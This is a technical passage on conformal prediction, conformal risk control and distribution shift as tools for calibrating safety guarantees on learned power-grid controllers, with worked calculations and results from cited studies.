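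The calibration cases must contain the actions that the agent chooses. An agent that compares 50 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted loading tends to pick actions whose predicted loading is too low. A margin computed from errors on randomly chosen actions would therefore be too small.

### Average coverage and coverage in a given state

The 95% is an average over cases. Suppose 90% of the cases are calm hours and 10% are stressed hours. A limit that holds in 99% of the calm hours and 59% of the stressed ones holds in 95% of cases overall, so it satisfies the guarantee. But an operator who relies on it in stressed hours can expect it to fail in 41% of them.

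Marginal coverage is the average coverage over all cases, and conditional coverage is the coverage within a given state. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every state and still give useful limits. Almost every grid state occurs only once, so its error can't be estimated from other cases of the same state. A partial remedy is to calibrate calm and stressed hours separately, but each group then needs at least 19 cases for α = 0.05. This doesn't help with a grid layout that never came up in calibration, because that layout has no group.

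The guarantee also averages over the possible calibration sets. For any particular set of 199 cases, the true coverage is fixed and may be above or below 95%. Across sets, the coverage follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and about one set in 25 gives coverage below 92%. A grid company has only one calibration set and can't tell whether its coverage is that low.

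### Limiting a loss instead of a prediction error

An operator cares less about whether a prediction was accurate than about whether a decision led to an overload. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits the expected value of a loss that the designer chooses. For a handover threshold τ like Zhang's, let the loss be 1 if the agent keeps control and its action causes an overload, and 0 otherwise. The rule takes the highest threshold for which, at that threshold and every lower one,

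(n R̂(τ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α

where R̂(τ) is the average loss on the calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 999 cases and α = 0.02, the agent may cause at most 19 overloads at the chosen threshold.

If we also knew the new case's loss, we could choose the threshold so that the average loss over all n+1 cases was at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would also be at most α. We don't know its loss, so the rule uses the largest possible loss, B, instead. This can only make the threshold more cautious, which never increases the loss, so the bound still holds. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise.

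The rule usually comes close to its target. In a test on medical images with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the standard rule can still leave part of the allowed loss unused, and constructs a less conservative rule.

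The argument requires that the loss never rise as the controller becomes more cautious, and that the most cautious setting meet the target in every case. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the rule to controllers built from written requirements, sets out the second condition. Both conditions hold in the example because the loss ignores whatever happens after a handover. If the loss also counted the optimiser's overloads, the first condition could fail because the optimiser might overload a line that the agent would have kept within its limit. The second could fail because in some states no available action would prevent an overload.

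Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise as the setting becomes more cautious, the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They fix this by assigning each setting the worst loss found at that setting or any more cautious one. The corrected loss can't rise, so the proof applies again, though the rule may become more cautious than necessary.

A loss of 1 for any overload also treats a line at 101% of its limit the same as one at 150%. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method from the expected loss to the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which better suits rare but severe failures. The extended method still requires exchangeable cases and a loss that never increases as the agent becomes more cautious.

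### A confidence level for the calibration itself

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, address the problem of an unlucky calibration set. Their method gives a guarantee with two numbers: with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the controller's risk is at most α. It treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis that the risk is above α, and accepts the setting only if the data reject that hypothesis. If k of n independent cases end in a violation, the p-value is the chance of seeing k or fewer at a true risk of exactly α:

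p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k)

The test accepts a single candidate if p ≤ δ. With N candidates, there are more chances for one to pass by luck, so the simplest correction (Bonferroni's) requires p ≤ δ/N. A designer who knows in advance which settings are safer can instead test them from most to least cautious and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. The loss does not have to fall steadily as settings become more cautious, because each setting has its own test.

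The extra confidence requires a stricter limit on violations. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.05, conformal risk control allows up to 49 violations. At δ = 0.1, *Learn then Test* allows up to 40 for a single setting and 32 when it compares 20 settings with Bonferroni's correction.

For one controller fixed in advance, we can turn the same calculation around and ask for the highest risk that the data do not reject. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which solves

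P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) = δ

for p. The limits of 13% and 45% a week given earlier for the 2026 challenge controller and for Dogoulis and Cordy's agent are bounds of this kind, with δ = 0.05. When there are no violations at all, the equation becomes (1−p)ⁿ = δ. Showing that the risk is at most α then takes

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α)

cases. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this is 44.9, so 45 cases without a violation are enough. With one violation the requirement rises to 77 cases, and with two to 105. The designer has to fix the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

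Like Zhang's threshold, all of these results apply to one policy, so engineers need to recalibrate if they change the agent, the threshold or the optimiser. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) includes such changes in the calibration. Its adjustable parameter is part of the policy and controls the policy's distribution over actions. The method sets this parameter using data from a safe policy.

### From one decision to a week of decisions

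One decision every five minutes is 2,016 decisions a week. If 5% of them lead to a violation, there are about 100 violations a week. The probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound). The simplest way to keep the chance of any violation during the week to at most 5% is therefore to limit each decision's probability of violation to 0.05/2,016, or about one in 40,000.

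For such a small α, the conformal rank k is no larger than n only if n is at least 40,319. With exactly that many cases, the limit is the worst score among them. The zero-failure formula requires about 93,000 cases without a violation for 90% confidence.

Twenty simulated weeks contain 40,320 steps, which is enough in number, but the steps are not exchangeable because consecutive ones share the same weather, grid layout and faults. A single bad afternoon can produce dozens of large errors. Taking one random step from each of 40,319 separate weeks would solve this, but it would require a lot of computation in a simulator or more than 770 years of historical records.

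If we treat each week as one case, dependence between the steps within a week no longer matters, because only the weeks have to be exchangeable. The score can be the highest loading in the week, or the loss can be 1 if any line is overloaded during the week. A conformal limit with α = 0.05 then needs at least 19 weeks of calibration data. If 45 weeks pass without a violation, we can say with 90% confidence that at most 5% of weeks have one.

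However, the result describes only complete weeks. With a loss of 0 or 1, a brief overload on Sunday night counts the same as a blackout on Monday morning. An operator can't use a weekly bound to decide midweek whether to take over from the agent, but might be able to use a bound on the next step's loading. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen period. Over four weeks, the union bound turns 5% into 20%. Any change to the agent or its fallback requires calibration data from a new set of complete weeks. If only the network that predicts line loadings for a display changes, new predictions for the old cases are enough, as long as the display doesn't affect what the agent does.

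### Tests on learned controllers

The recent studies that tested learned controllers did so outside power grids. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*, combined step-level and episode-level calibration for a simulated car that has to overtake on a highway. The car's normal controller drives ahead and ignores other cars. A learned safe policy can take over, and a learned value function predicts how close the car would then come to a collision or the edge of the road.

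For the step-level part, the team drew one random state from each of 10,000 runs and measured how far the value function overestimated safety. The car switches to the safe policy when the predicted value minus the conformal margin is zero or less. The team acknowledges that switching changes which states the car meets afterwards, so these are no longer exchangeable with the calibration states. A smaller α makes the car switch earlier, but it did not consistently reduce violations. One likely reason is that early switching put the safe policy into states that were rare in its training. At α = 0.06, the model with the largest margin had the most violations of the five models, in 22% of its 50 runs.

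A grid agent that hands over to an optimiser has the same problem, because each handover changes the later grid states. Tabbara and colleagues therefore base their certificate on complete runs of the final controller. The normal controller alone had a violation in 46% of 50 runs. The rate was 4% with an ensemble of five safety models and 2% with the best single model.

Their theorem gives the probability of a safe run a beta distribution that depends on the number of violations. The proof chooses α after counting the violations, but the coverage theorem requires α to be fixed beforehand. The certificate is still usable because the δ-quantile of that distribution is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is proved independently. For the ensemble's two violations in 50 runs, the limit on the violation rate is about 10% at 90% confidence, if the team fixed the ensemble's settings before the runs.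 The best single model had one violation, so its limit would be 7.6% if the team had chosen that model in advance. Because it is the best of five models tested, Bonferroni's correction raises the limit to 11%, slightly worse than the ensemble's.

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), Beirami and Islam used only step-level calibration. They trained a PPO agent to control the throttle of a simulated F-16 and added a filter that predicts a conformal interval for the airspeed. The filter changes the throttle setting if the aircraft might miss its required speed range. In the hardest scenario, the agent met the requirement in 60% of runs without a filter, 75% with a rule-based filter and 95% with the conformal filter.

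The improvement is large, but the calibration does not guarantee it. The interval has a nominal coverage of 70% for one step, and the filter looks six steps ahead, so the union bound on the chance of at least one error is 180%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. The calibration data also came from normal flight, while the test added noise, delays and a different aerodynamic model. The 95% figure comes from 19 of 20 runs, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 18% on the failure rate at 90% confidence. That limit applies only to runs of this scenario.

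Another approach is to put an interval around the policy's return. A recording ends before the full return is known, so in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), Gan, Lu and colleagues add up the rewards of the next k steps and draw the rest from a learned distribution of returns. They calibrate on random subsamples to reduce dependence over time, and weight the subsamples to resemble the test states.

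The resulting coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration cases, and it falls short of 1−α by two error terms. One comes from errors in the weights, and the other comes from errors in the learned distribution. The second term is proportional to √(γᵏ), where γ is the discount factor and k is the number of observed steps. With γ = 0.8, as in the paper's two main examples, using five observed steps reduces this term by 43%. With γ = 0.99, a more typical value for a grid agent, five steps reduce it by only 2.5%, and halving it takes 138 steps, or eleven and a half hours of grid operation.

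Those two examples were a process with two states and another with a two-dimensional state. In both, coverage was close to the intended 90%, while intervals taken directly from the learned distribution contained the actual return less often than intended. A third test, on the standard Mountain Car task, used a policy that follows a learned agent 20% of the time and acts randomly otherwise. Even a correct interval for the return would not limit violations, because an agent can earn a good return in a week with an overload.

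The method can also evaluate a new policy from recordings of an old one, but each step multiplies a recording's weight by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is about 13,800. A few recordings can then outweigh all the others. This makes it hard to get a useful bound from another policy's recordings for a week of grid operation.

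*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) covers only single decisions. Its method decides whether to treat each of many independent people, and limits the probability of treating someone who would have done better without treatment. In a randomised experiment, this guarantee holds for any finite number of cases. The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so the method uses substitutes for the missing outcome.

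The corresponding question for a grid is whether a switching action would do more harm than leaving the grid alone. A simulator removes the main difficulty because it can run both options from the same state, but the guarantee would still cover only one action in one independently drawn state. The paper tests the method in simulations and on an experiment with AI conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It does not test the method on grids or on sequences of actions.

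### Calibrating grid decisions against violations

The study with direct evidence on power grids uses an optimiser instead of a learned agent. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) schedules generation and reserves 15 minutes ahead, while wind farm output is still uncertain. Neural networks predict a set of possible wind outputs, and the optimiser finds the cheapest schedule that works for every output in the set. A larger set means more reserves and higher costs.

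The usual approach makes the set of wind outputs that the schedule must handle just large enough to contain the actual output in, say, 95% of cases. This set is larger than necessary, because a schedule often also works for outputs outside it. Stratigakos and colleagues therefore calibrate the size of the set directly against violations, with a loss of 1 if the schedule breaks any reserve or line limit under the actual wind output.

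This loss can rise as the set grows, because the optimiser chooses a different schedule, which may fail where the old one would have worked. If a case has losses of 0, 1 and 0 at three increasing sizes, the correction described earlier changes them to 1, 1 and 0. The team solved the scheduling problem for 40 sizes and 1,500 calibration cases, up to 60,000 problems, and chose the smallest size that met the condition for conformal risk control. At a target of 95%, that condition allows at most 74 violations among the 1,500 cases.

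The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable and that the prediction model and the list of set sizes were fixed before calibration. It also assumes that the largest set contains every physically possible output and that the schedule works for every output in the set. The next table shows how often all limits held in about 4,400 later test cases, for two set shapes on a 5-bus and a 73-bus grid.

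| Grid and shape of the set | Calibrated against | Target 70% | Target 90% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bus, ellipsoid | violations | 75.2% | 92.9% | 95.5% |
| 5-bus, ellipsoid | coverage | 81.2% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| 5-bus, polyhedron | violations | 73.5% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| 5-bus, polyhedron | coverage | 80.4% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| 73-bus, ellipsoid | violations | 76.2% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
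| 73-bus, ellipsoid | coverage | 90.0% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 73-bus, polyhedron | violations | 80.3% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| 73-bus, polyhedron | coverage | 91.4% | 97.1% | 98.5% |

Calibrating against violations came closer to the target in most comparisons. Calibrating against coverage cost about 0.7% more on the small grid and 5% more on the large one, averaged over all shapes and targets. The difference between the two criteria is clearest for the ellipsoid on the 73-bus grid at the 70% target, where the set contained the actual wind output in only 49% of cases but the schedule stayed within all limits in 76%.

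The ellipsoid narrowly missed two targets on the larger grid, reaching 89.92% against 90% and 94.41% against 95%. These misses don't contradict the guarantee, which is an average over calibration sets. Even with independent cases, random variation in the calibration and test data would be about 0.65 percentage points at the 95% target, slightly more than the 0.59-point shortfall there. But the assumptions were also not fully met, because the test cases came later in time than the calibration cases and the team had to relax some of the optimiser's limits to solve a few cases on the 73-bus grid. The correction for rising losses produced a larger set in 20 of 24 comparisons on this grid, and without it the 94.41% would have been 93.68%.

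The percentages refer to single 15-minute schedules. A week has 672 of them, so if 95% keep all limits, about 34 a week break at least one. The limits come from the DC approximation and leave out voltages and the loss of a line, so a schedule that passes this test may still fail an N-1 check.

The same approach could set the handover threshold of a learned grid agent. Each case would be a whole week, because handovers affect later states. Engineers would fix a list of thresholds, run the complete controller through 200 simulated weeks at each one, and count the weeks with a violation. Starting with the most cautious threshold, they would accept each one that had at most five such weeks and stop at the first that had more. The last accepted threshold would keep the weekly violation rate at or below 5% with 90% confidence, as long as the simulated weeks are independent draws from the conditions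 the agent will meet. If even the most cautious threshold has more than five weeks with violations, the method certifies none, and the optimiser itself may be causing the violations.

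## What happens to estimates and guarantees when conditions change

Every guarantee in the last section assumes that new cases come from the same conditions as the calibration cases. On a real grid, this rarely holds for long. Companies build lines and solar parks, heat waves arrive, sensors fail, and the agent's own actions change the states it encounters. Some of these changes leave a guarantee almost intact, but others can reduce actual coverage to below 10% when the nominal level is 90%.

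### Which part of the model changes

The probability of a whole episode is a product:

p(episode) = p(s₀) × Π_t O(o_t|s_t) π(a_t|o_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

Here p(s₀) describes the starting state, O the measurements o_t that reach the agent, and π the agent's choice of action. P combines the physics f with the random disturbances w to give the next state. Each change on the grid alters at least one of these factors.

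| Change | Factor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| New line or topology | P | The same action moves different flows |
| More solar and storage | P, through w | Flows peak at other hours, and batteries add new quantities to the state |
| Extreme weather | P, through w | Faults become more frequent and coincide, and heat lowers line limits |
| Bad measurements | O | The agent sees a load or flow that differs from the real one |
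| Simulator error | P | The real grid responds differently from the one used for calibration |
| The agent's own effect | π | A retrained agent or a new threshold leads to different states |

A new topology is easier to deal with if the agent's input describes it. The input is then unusual, but the physics for that input has not changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs X changes but the distribution of the outcome Y for any given input stays the same. If the input has no entry for a new line, the same observed state now leads to different flows. Some corrections for covariate shift do not help when a line parameter in the simulator is wrong.

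### How much coverage a shift can cost

Conformal prediction works because the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If storms become three times as common, high ranks become more likely and the proof fails. The damage has a limit, though, which depends on the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

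d_TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

"The new score is at most q" is one such event. Whatever limit q the calibration produced, the probability of staying within it changes by at most d_TV. As *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) sets out, it follows that

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(P, Q)

The loading limit in the earlier example holds in 99% of calm hours and 59% of stressed ones, so its coverage is 95% when 10% of hours are stressed. If the stressed share rises to 30% and nothing else changes, d_TV is 0.2 and the bound guarantees only 75% coverage, although the actual coverage is 87%.

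*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) extends the bound to data that drift or depend on each other. The designer gives each calibration case i a weight w_i in advance, for example a lower one for older cases. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ_i w_i d_TV(Z, Zⁱ)

where Z is the whole sequence of cases including the new one, Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped, and the weights add up to 1. If the data are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing and the loss is zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the bound by noting that a swap can't alter the distribution of the scores more than it alters the distribution of the data. Lower weights for old cases make the bound tighter on a drifting grid, but leave fewer cases to estimate the limit from.

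These bounds can also become uninformative. If a topology never came up in calibration, the old and new states have nothing in common, d_TV is 1, and the bound permits any coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses a smaller distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores. Suppose all calibration scores ended in an even digit and all new ones in an odd digit. Their total variation distance would be 1, but their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be close to zero, and the old limit would still work. In the paper's own example, the total variation bound allows a coverage loss that tends to 2, even though coverage can't fall by more than 1, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still gives 90% coverage in the long run.

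Guarantees for whole weeks are more fragile than guarantees for single steps. If a week's 2,016 steps are independent and the distribution of each shifts by only 0.001, the distribution of whole weeks can shift by as much as 1 − 0.999²⁰¹⁶, or about 0.87. A change too small to notice in a single step can therefore make a weekly guarantee nearly useless.

An operator still cannot tell from any of this how large the shift is. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* argues that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the two densities, and derives substitutes that require only new inputs, not their outcomes.

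### Reweighting the calibration cases

Under covariate shift, the calibration set contains the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects the proportions by weighting each calibration score by the density ratio

w(x) = (probability of x in new conditions) / (probability of x in calibration)

In the example above, each stressed hour gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each calm hour a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The limit is the score at which the running total of weights reaches 95% of their sum. This sum includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite. If the ratio is correct, coverage is again at least 95% on average over the new conditions.

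The price is a smaller effective sample. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) recommends a common rule of thumb for its size, which is

n̂ = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

With these weights, 900 calm and 100 stressed cases give an effective sample size n̂ of about 690 instead of 1,000, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next.

The rule of thumb can be far too optimistic about rare conditions. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers a ratio of about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. These ratios would arise if, say, a type of storm occurred in one in 2,000 calibration hours and slightly more than one in 100 new hours. With 2,000 calibration cases, n̂ is about 1,670, even though on average only one of the 2,000 comes from such a storm. A bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the same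 set as if it had 95 cases. The paper identifies which of several methods gives the narrowest valid limits in each situation, and extends its guarantee to ratios estimated from data.

Reweighting requires the ratio of an input's probability density under the new conditions to its density under the calibration conditions. The usual way to estimate this ratio is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If both sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Grid states have hundreds or thousands of variables, so a classifier can often separate the two sets perfectly by some irrelevant detail, which makes the estimated ratios either close to zero or extremely large.

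The ratio also exists only if new inputs never fall where the calibration distribution has no probability, a condition stated in *KMM-CP* (2026). No weighting of old cases can represent a topology that the calibration set lacks. If the ratio is accurate, the method at least fails visibly, because the 95% limit becomes infinite when a new state's weight exceeds 5% of the total, including its own. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000, this happens when the new state's weight is above about 53. A controller could take an infinite limit as a signal to hand over.

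### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Robust conformal prediction requires knowing only how far the new conditions can be from the old ones, not what they look like. The simplest version follows from the total variation bound. If d_TV is at most ρ, calibrating at an error rate of α − ρ keeps coverage at 1 − α or higher. With 199 calibration cases, α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.03, the limit is the 196th score instead of the 190th. If ρ is 0.05 or more, no finite limit is possible.

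*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible distance that allows every score to grow by up to ε and a share ρ of cases to become arbitrarily bad. The limit is the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the scores, plus ε. On a grid, ε could allow for a small error in every line parameter and ρ for rare faults outside the data.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the values chosen for ε and ρ, which engineers cannot determine from the calibration data. They could use the largest change between past years, but the first year with a new type of inverter might well exceed it. If they choose very large values to be safe, the agent hands over control almost all the time.

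### Adjusting the limit after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced, makes no assumption about the shift at all. It widens the limit after each error and narrows it slightly after each success, by changing the error rate α_t at which it calibrates:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − e_t)

The error indicator e_t is 1 if the outcome broke its limit and 0 if not. With a target α of 5% and a step size η of 0.01, an error lowers α_t by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Adding up T of these updates gives

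(average error) − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (ηT)

At α_t below 0 the limit is infinite and errors are impossible, and above 1 every outcome counts as an error. As a result, α_t always stays between −η and 1 + η, and the average error is within

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (ηT)

of the target, whatever the grid does. For one week of 2,016 steps with α₁ = 0.05, this is 0.96/20.16, or 4.8 percentage points. The bound therefore permits a weekly error rate of 9.8%, almost twice the target.

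The equation before the bound shows that a week's error rate can be higher when α_t starts higher. In a first week that starts at 0.05, α_t can fall by at most 0.06, so the error rate can't exceed 5.3%. But a calm week without errors can raise α_t almost to 1, which makes the limits far too narrow. The error rate in the following week can then reach 10.1%. That week can begin with 107 consecutive errors, or about nine hours of wrong limits, before α_t falls from its highest value to below zero. This is the worst case, but long calm periods followed by storms are common on a grid.

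Later versions improve how fast the method adapts more than the kind of guarantee it gives. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) adjusts the limit itself in shrinking steps, so that the limit settles when conditions are stable. But if the step size falls with the square root of time, the limit adapts to a storm after a year at only 1/324 of its original speed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods. Unlike an earlier result, it doesn't require knowing the size of the shift, but its bound on local coverage assumes that the error rate changes smoothly with α_t. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises its earlier predictions, but still proves only that the average error approaches the target as time goes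 to infinity.

All these methods need the outcome soon after the decision. The loading in the next step is known within five minutes, and whether a blackout occurs within the hour is known twelve steps later. If each case is a whole week, a year supplies only 52 outcomes, and with η = 0.01 the bound is 185 percentage points. Outcomes are also missing when the agent hands over control, because the grid's response then reflects the optimiser's action instead of the agent's. Only a simulator can supply the missing outcome, and any errors in the simulator will affect it.

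I would use adaptive limits to keep a display of predicted loadings roughly calibrated over months, but not to decide whether an agent may switch a line at a particular moment.

### When the controller causes the shift

Using a calibrated margin can invalidate it, because the controller then meets states that differ from those in the calibration, as with the car in the last section. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a safe controller unsafe. The state x must not fall below zero. Positive control lowers x, but the controller's model predicts that it raises x. During calibration, a simple controller always applies negative control, so x rises and every run is safe. Calibration correctly finds a large model error, and the new controller compensates with a large margin.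 Close to zero, it therefore applies strong positive control, which pushes x below zero.

*Conformal Policy Control* deals with this by limiting how much the policy can change at once. It estimates the new policy's expected loss ℓ from the records of a safe one:

E_new[ℓ] = E_safe[ℓ × π_new(a|x) / π_safe(a|x)]

This is again a density ratio, but it can be computed directly because both policies output their action probabilities. The method caps the ratio at a value β. With β = 5, no action is more than five times as likely as under the safe policy, so a violation rate of 0.5% can rise to at most 2.5%. Calibration on the safe policy's records usually allows a larger β than this worst-case bound does. The search tests increasing values of β and keeps the last one before the risk target is missed. To enforce the cap, the controller draws actions from the two policies and rejects some of them.

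An action that the safe policy never takes has an infinite ratio, so the method can't introduce a new kind of switching. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it covers only the last row of the table above. The formula keeps the distribution of situations x fixed too, but on a grid each switching action changes the states that follow, and over a week the ratios multiply into the extreme weights described in the last section. The experiments covered medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules.

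Another approach updates the controller in rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* for a car among pedestrians who react to its driving. The car starts with a safety distance large enough for any policy it might use. After each round of driving, the method calibrates the distance on the observed paths, calculates how far the next policy could change these paths, and adds that amount to the distance. It can therefore guarantee, before the next policy is used, that the policy will be safe with probability 1 − α in each round, with confidence 1 − δ in the calibration. The 2026 work extends the idea to controllers that react continuously to the state, and limits how much the model error may grow in each update.

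The calculation of how far paths can change requires Lipschitz constants, which are limits on how strongly a small change in control can affect the next state. Such constants exist for a car. Splitting a substation is a single jump with no small version, and a line that trips at its limit turns a tiny difference in loading into a large one in flow. The amount of data is a second obstacle. The method calibrates at the stricter level

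α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

which is above zero for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 only if n is at least 461. If each case is a week, every update needs nearly nine years of operation. A simulator can provide 461 weeks, but simulator error then becomes the shift that matters.

### Measured failures in power-system models

The clearest measured loss of coverage comes from a model of a single device. *Physics-Guided Dimension Reduction for Simulation-Free Operator Learning of Stiff Differential–Algebraic Systems* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict how a grid-forming inverter responds to a voltage drop. An inverter connects a battery or solar plant to the grid, and a grid-forming one also helps set the grid's voltage and frequency. The team calibrated 90% prediction bands on 100 simulated runs with grid voltages between 0.5 and 1.05 times the nominal value. The bands covered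 90.2% of the outcomes in 50 new runs from the same range, but only 9.7% in 50 runs between 0.2 and 0.5, where coverage of individual quantities ranged from 0.7% to 24.8%.

The proof does not rule this out. The two voltage ranges do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 and reweighting is impossible. Le and colleagues see the simultaneous collapse in coverage across all the bands as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs automatically. But coverage can be measured only once the true response is known, which is too late for a decision. In this test, checking whether the voltage was within the calibrated range would have caught every case, but a shift in a quantity that nobody thought to check would be harder to detect.

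A method can instead give no answer when the grid is in an unfamiliar state. Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026), in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, measured how often their method would abstain in this way on the Slovenian transmission grid. The method estimates how long a short circuit can last before generators fall out of step. It looks up previously simulated states with exactly the same lines in service, and abstains if there are none. On a synthetic 39-bus data set in which no line ever changes status, it answered 99.9996% of 1,044,797 queries. On seven months of Slovenian data it answered 73.47%, and only 56.34% when it could use nothing recorded after the query.

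Layouts on a real grid seldom return. The 4,393 hourly states contained 1,785 different layouts, of which 1,049 occurred once. Half of the others appeared only within a three-hour span. When the team froze the archive at a given date, the archive contained a matching layout for at most 2.84% of later states. A 95% limit needs at least 19 cases, and only 53 layouts had even ten states, so calibrating each layout separately would fail for almost all of them. Exact matching treats two layouts as unrelated even if they differ by only one distant line. Looser matching would find matches for more states, but someone would have to show that the differences it ignores don't matter.

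Abstention also adds simulation work. Cerar and colleagues simulated a screen that refers a state for full simulation if any estimate is missing or below 200 milliseconds. The screen caught 97.5% of the unsafe states but referred 81.3% of all states, although only 62.4% of all states were unsafe by the 200-millisecond criterion. The restriction to earlier data affected the accuracy of the answers much less, raising their average error by only 10%.

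For agents that switch substations, the effect of an unseen layout depends on the type of neural network. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) trained networks on the 14-bus grid to copy an expert program. The training data included outages of six lines, and the test added outages of two others. One graph network connects only equipment on the same busbar, while the improved version also connects equipment across a substation's two busbars. The table shows how often each network chose the expert's action and the share of days it completed with random outages.

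| Network | Expert's action, familiar layouts | Expert's action, new outages | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, new outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Graph | 73.0% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Improved graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Improved graph, trained on the new outages | – | 80.7% | – | 92.7% |
| No action | – | – | 46.6% | 54.2% |

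The fully connected network agreed with the expert less than half as often as before, but it completed almost as many days. This is partly because the new outages were easier, since even doing nothing worked more often, and partly because several actions can be equally good, as de Jong and colleagues point out. A fairer measure of the damage is the gap to a network trained on these outages, which is 9 percentage points for the fully connected network and 4.7 for the improved graph network. Drops in accuracy are a poor guide to drops in safety, so a guarantee should be based on the outcome that matters to the operator.

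Neural networks that replace the power-flow calculation have similar trouble with larger grids. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (*Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, 2026) trained three designs on grids of 30 to 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. Training on all the small grids worked about as well as training on the best single one, but was still less accurate than training on the large grid. Randomly changing the electrical parameters of lines reduced one design's error by 54.6%, while randomly removing lines and generators sometimes made the results worse.

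### Wrong inputs, accidental and deliberate

An agent may do badly in new conditions because the conditions are harder or because its information is worse. Hu and colleagues separated these causes by freezing trained agents and increasing the variability of the load by a factor of 1.4. The agents' return fell by 9.6% with uncorrected load estimates, and by 5.2% with either filtered estimates or the true loads. Poor information therefore caused roughly half of the loss, and filtering removed nearly all of that half. The share of runs that reached the end was 90% with uncorrected estimates, 96% with filtered ones and 98% with true loads. The simulator used the DC approximation and left out switching within substations, which makes the task easier than the one in Grid2Op.

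*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025), from the AI4REALNET project, reports a test in which the grid behaved normally but the agent received altered measurements. The test covered 35 episodes on the 14-bus grid. With random faults in the measurements, the agent kept more than 90% of its usual reward and survival time, except in the most extreme setting, where a new fault appeared at every step. Against an adversary that had learned to cause harm, both figures fell below 30%.

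This difference seems to come from which decisions change, and when. The number of changed decisions doesn't explain it, since the most frequent random faults changed 34 per 1,000 steps and the learned adversary changed 53. A random test samples mostly harmless moments, while an adversary concentrates on the few that can bring down the grid.

Deliberate manipulation of measurements is the worst kind of shift for a statistical guarantee. Calibration on random faults estimates an average over faults, but an adversary can choose the rare faults that the agent handles worst. Even thousands of successful tests with random faults would not justify a claim about deliberate manipulation. Protecting against it requires either securing and cross-checking the measurements or a bound that holds for every input within a given range.

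### What no detector can promise

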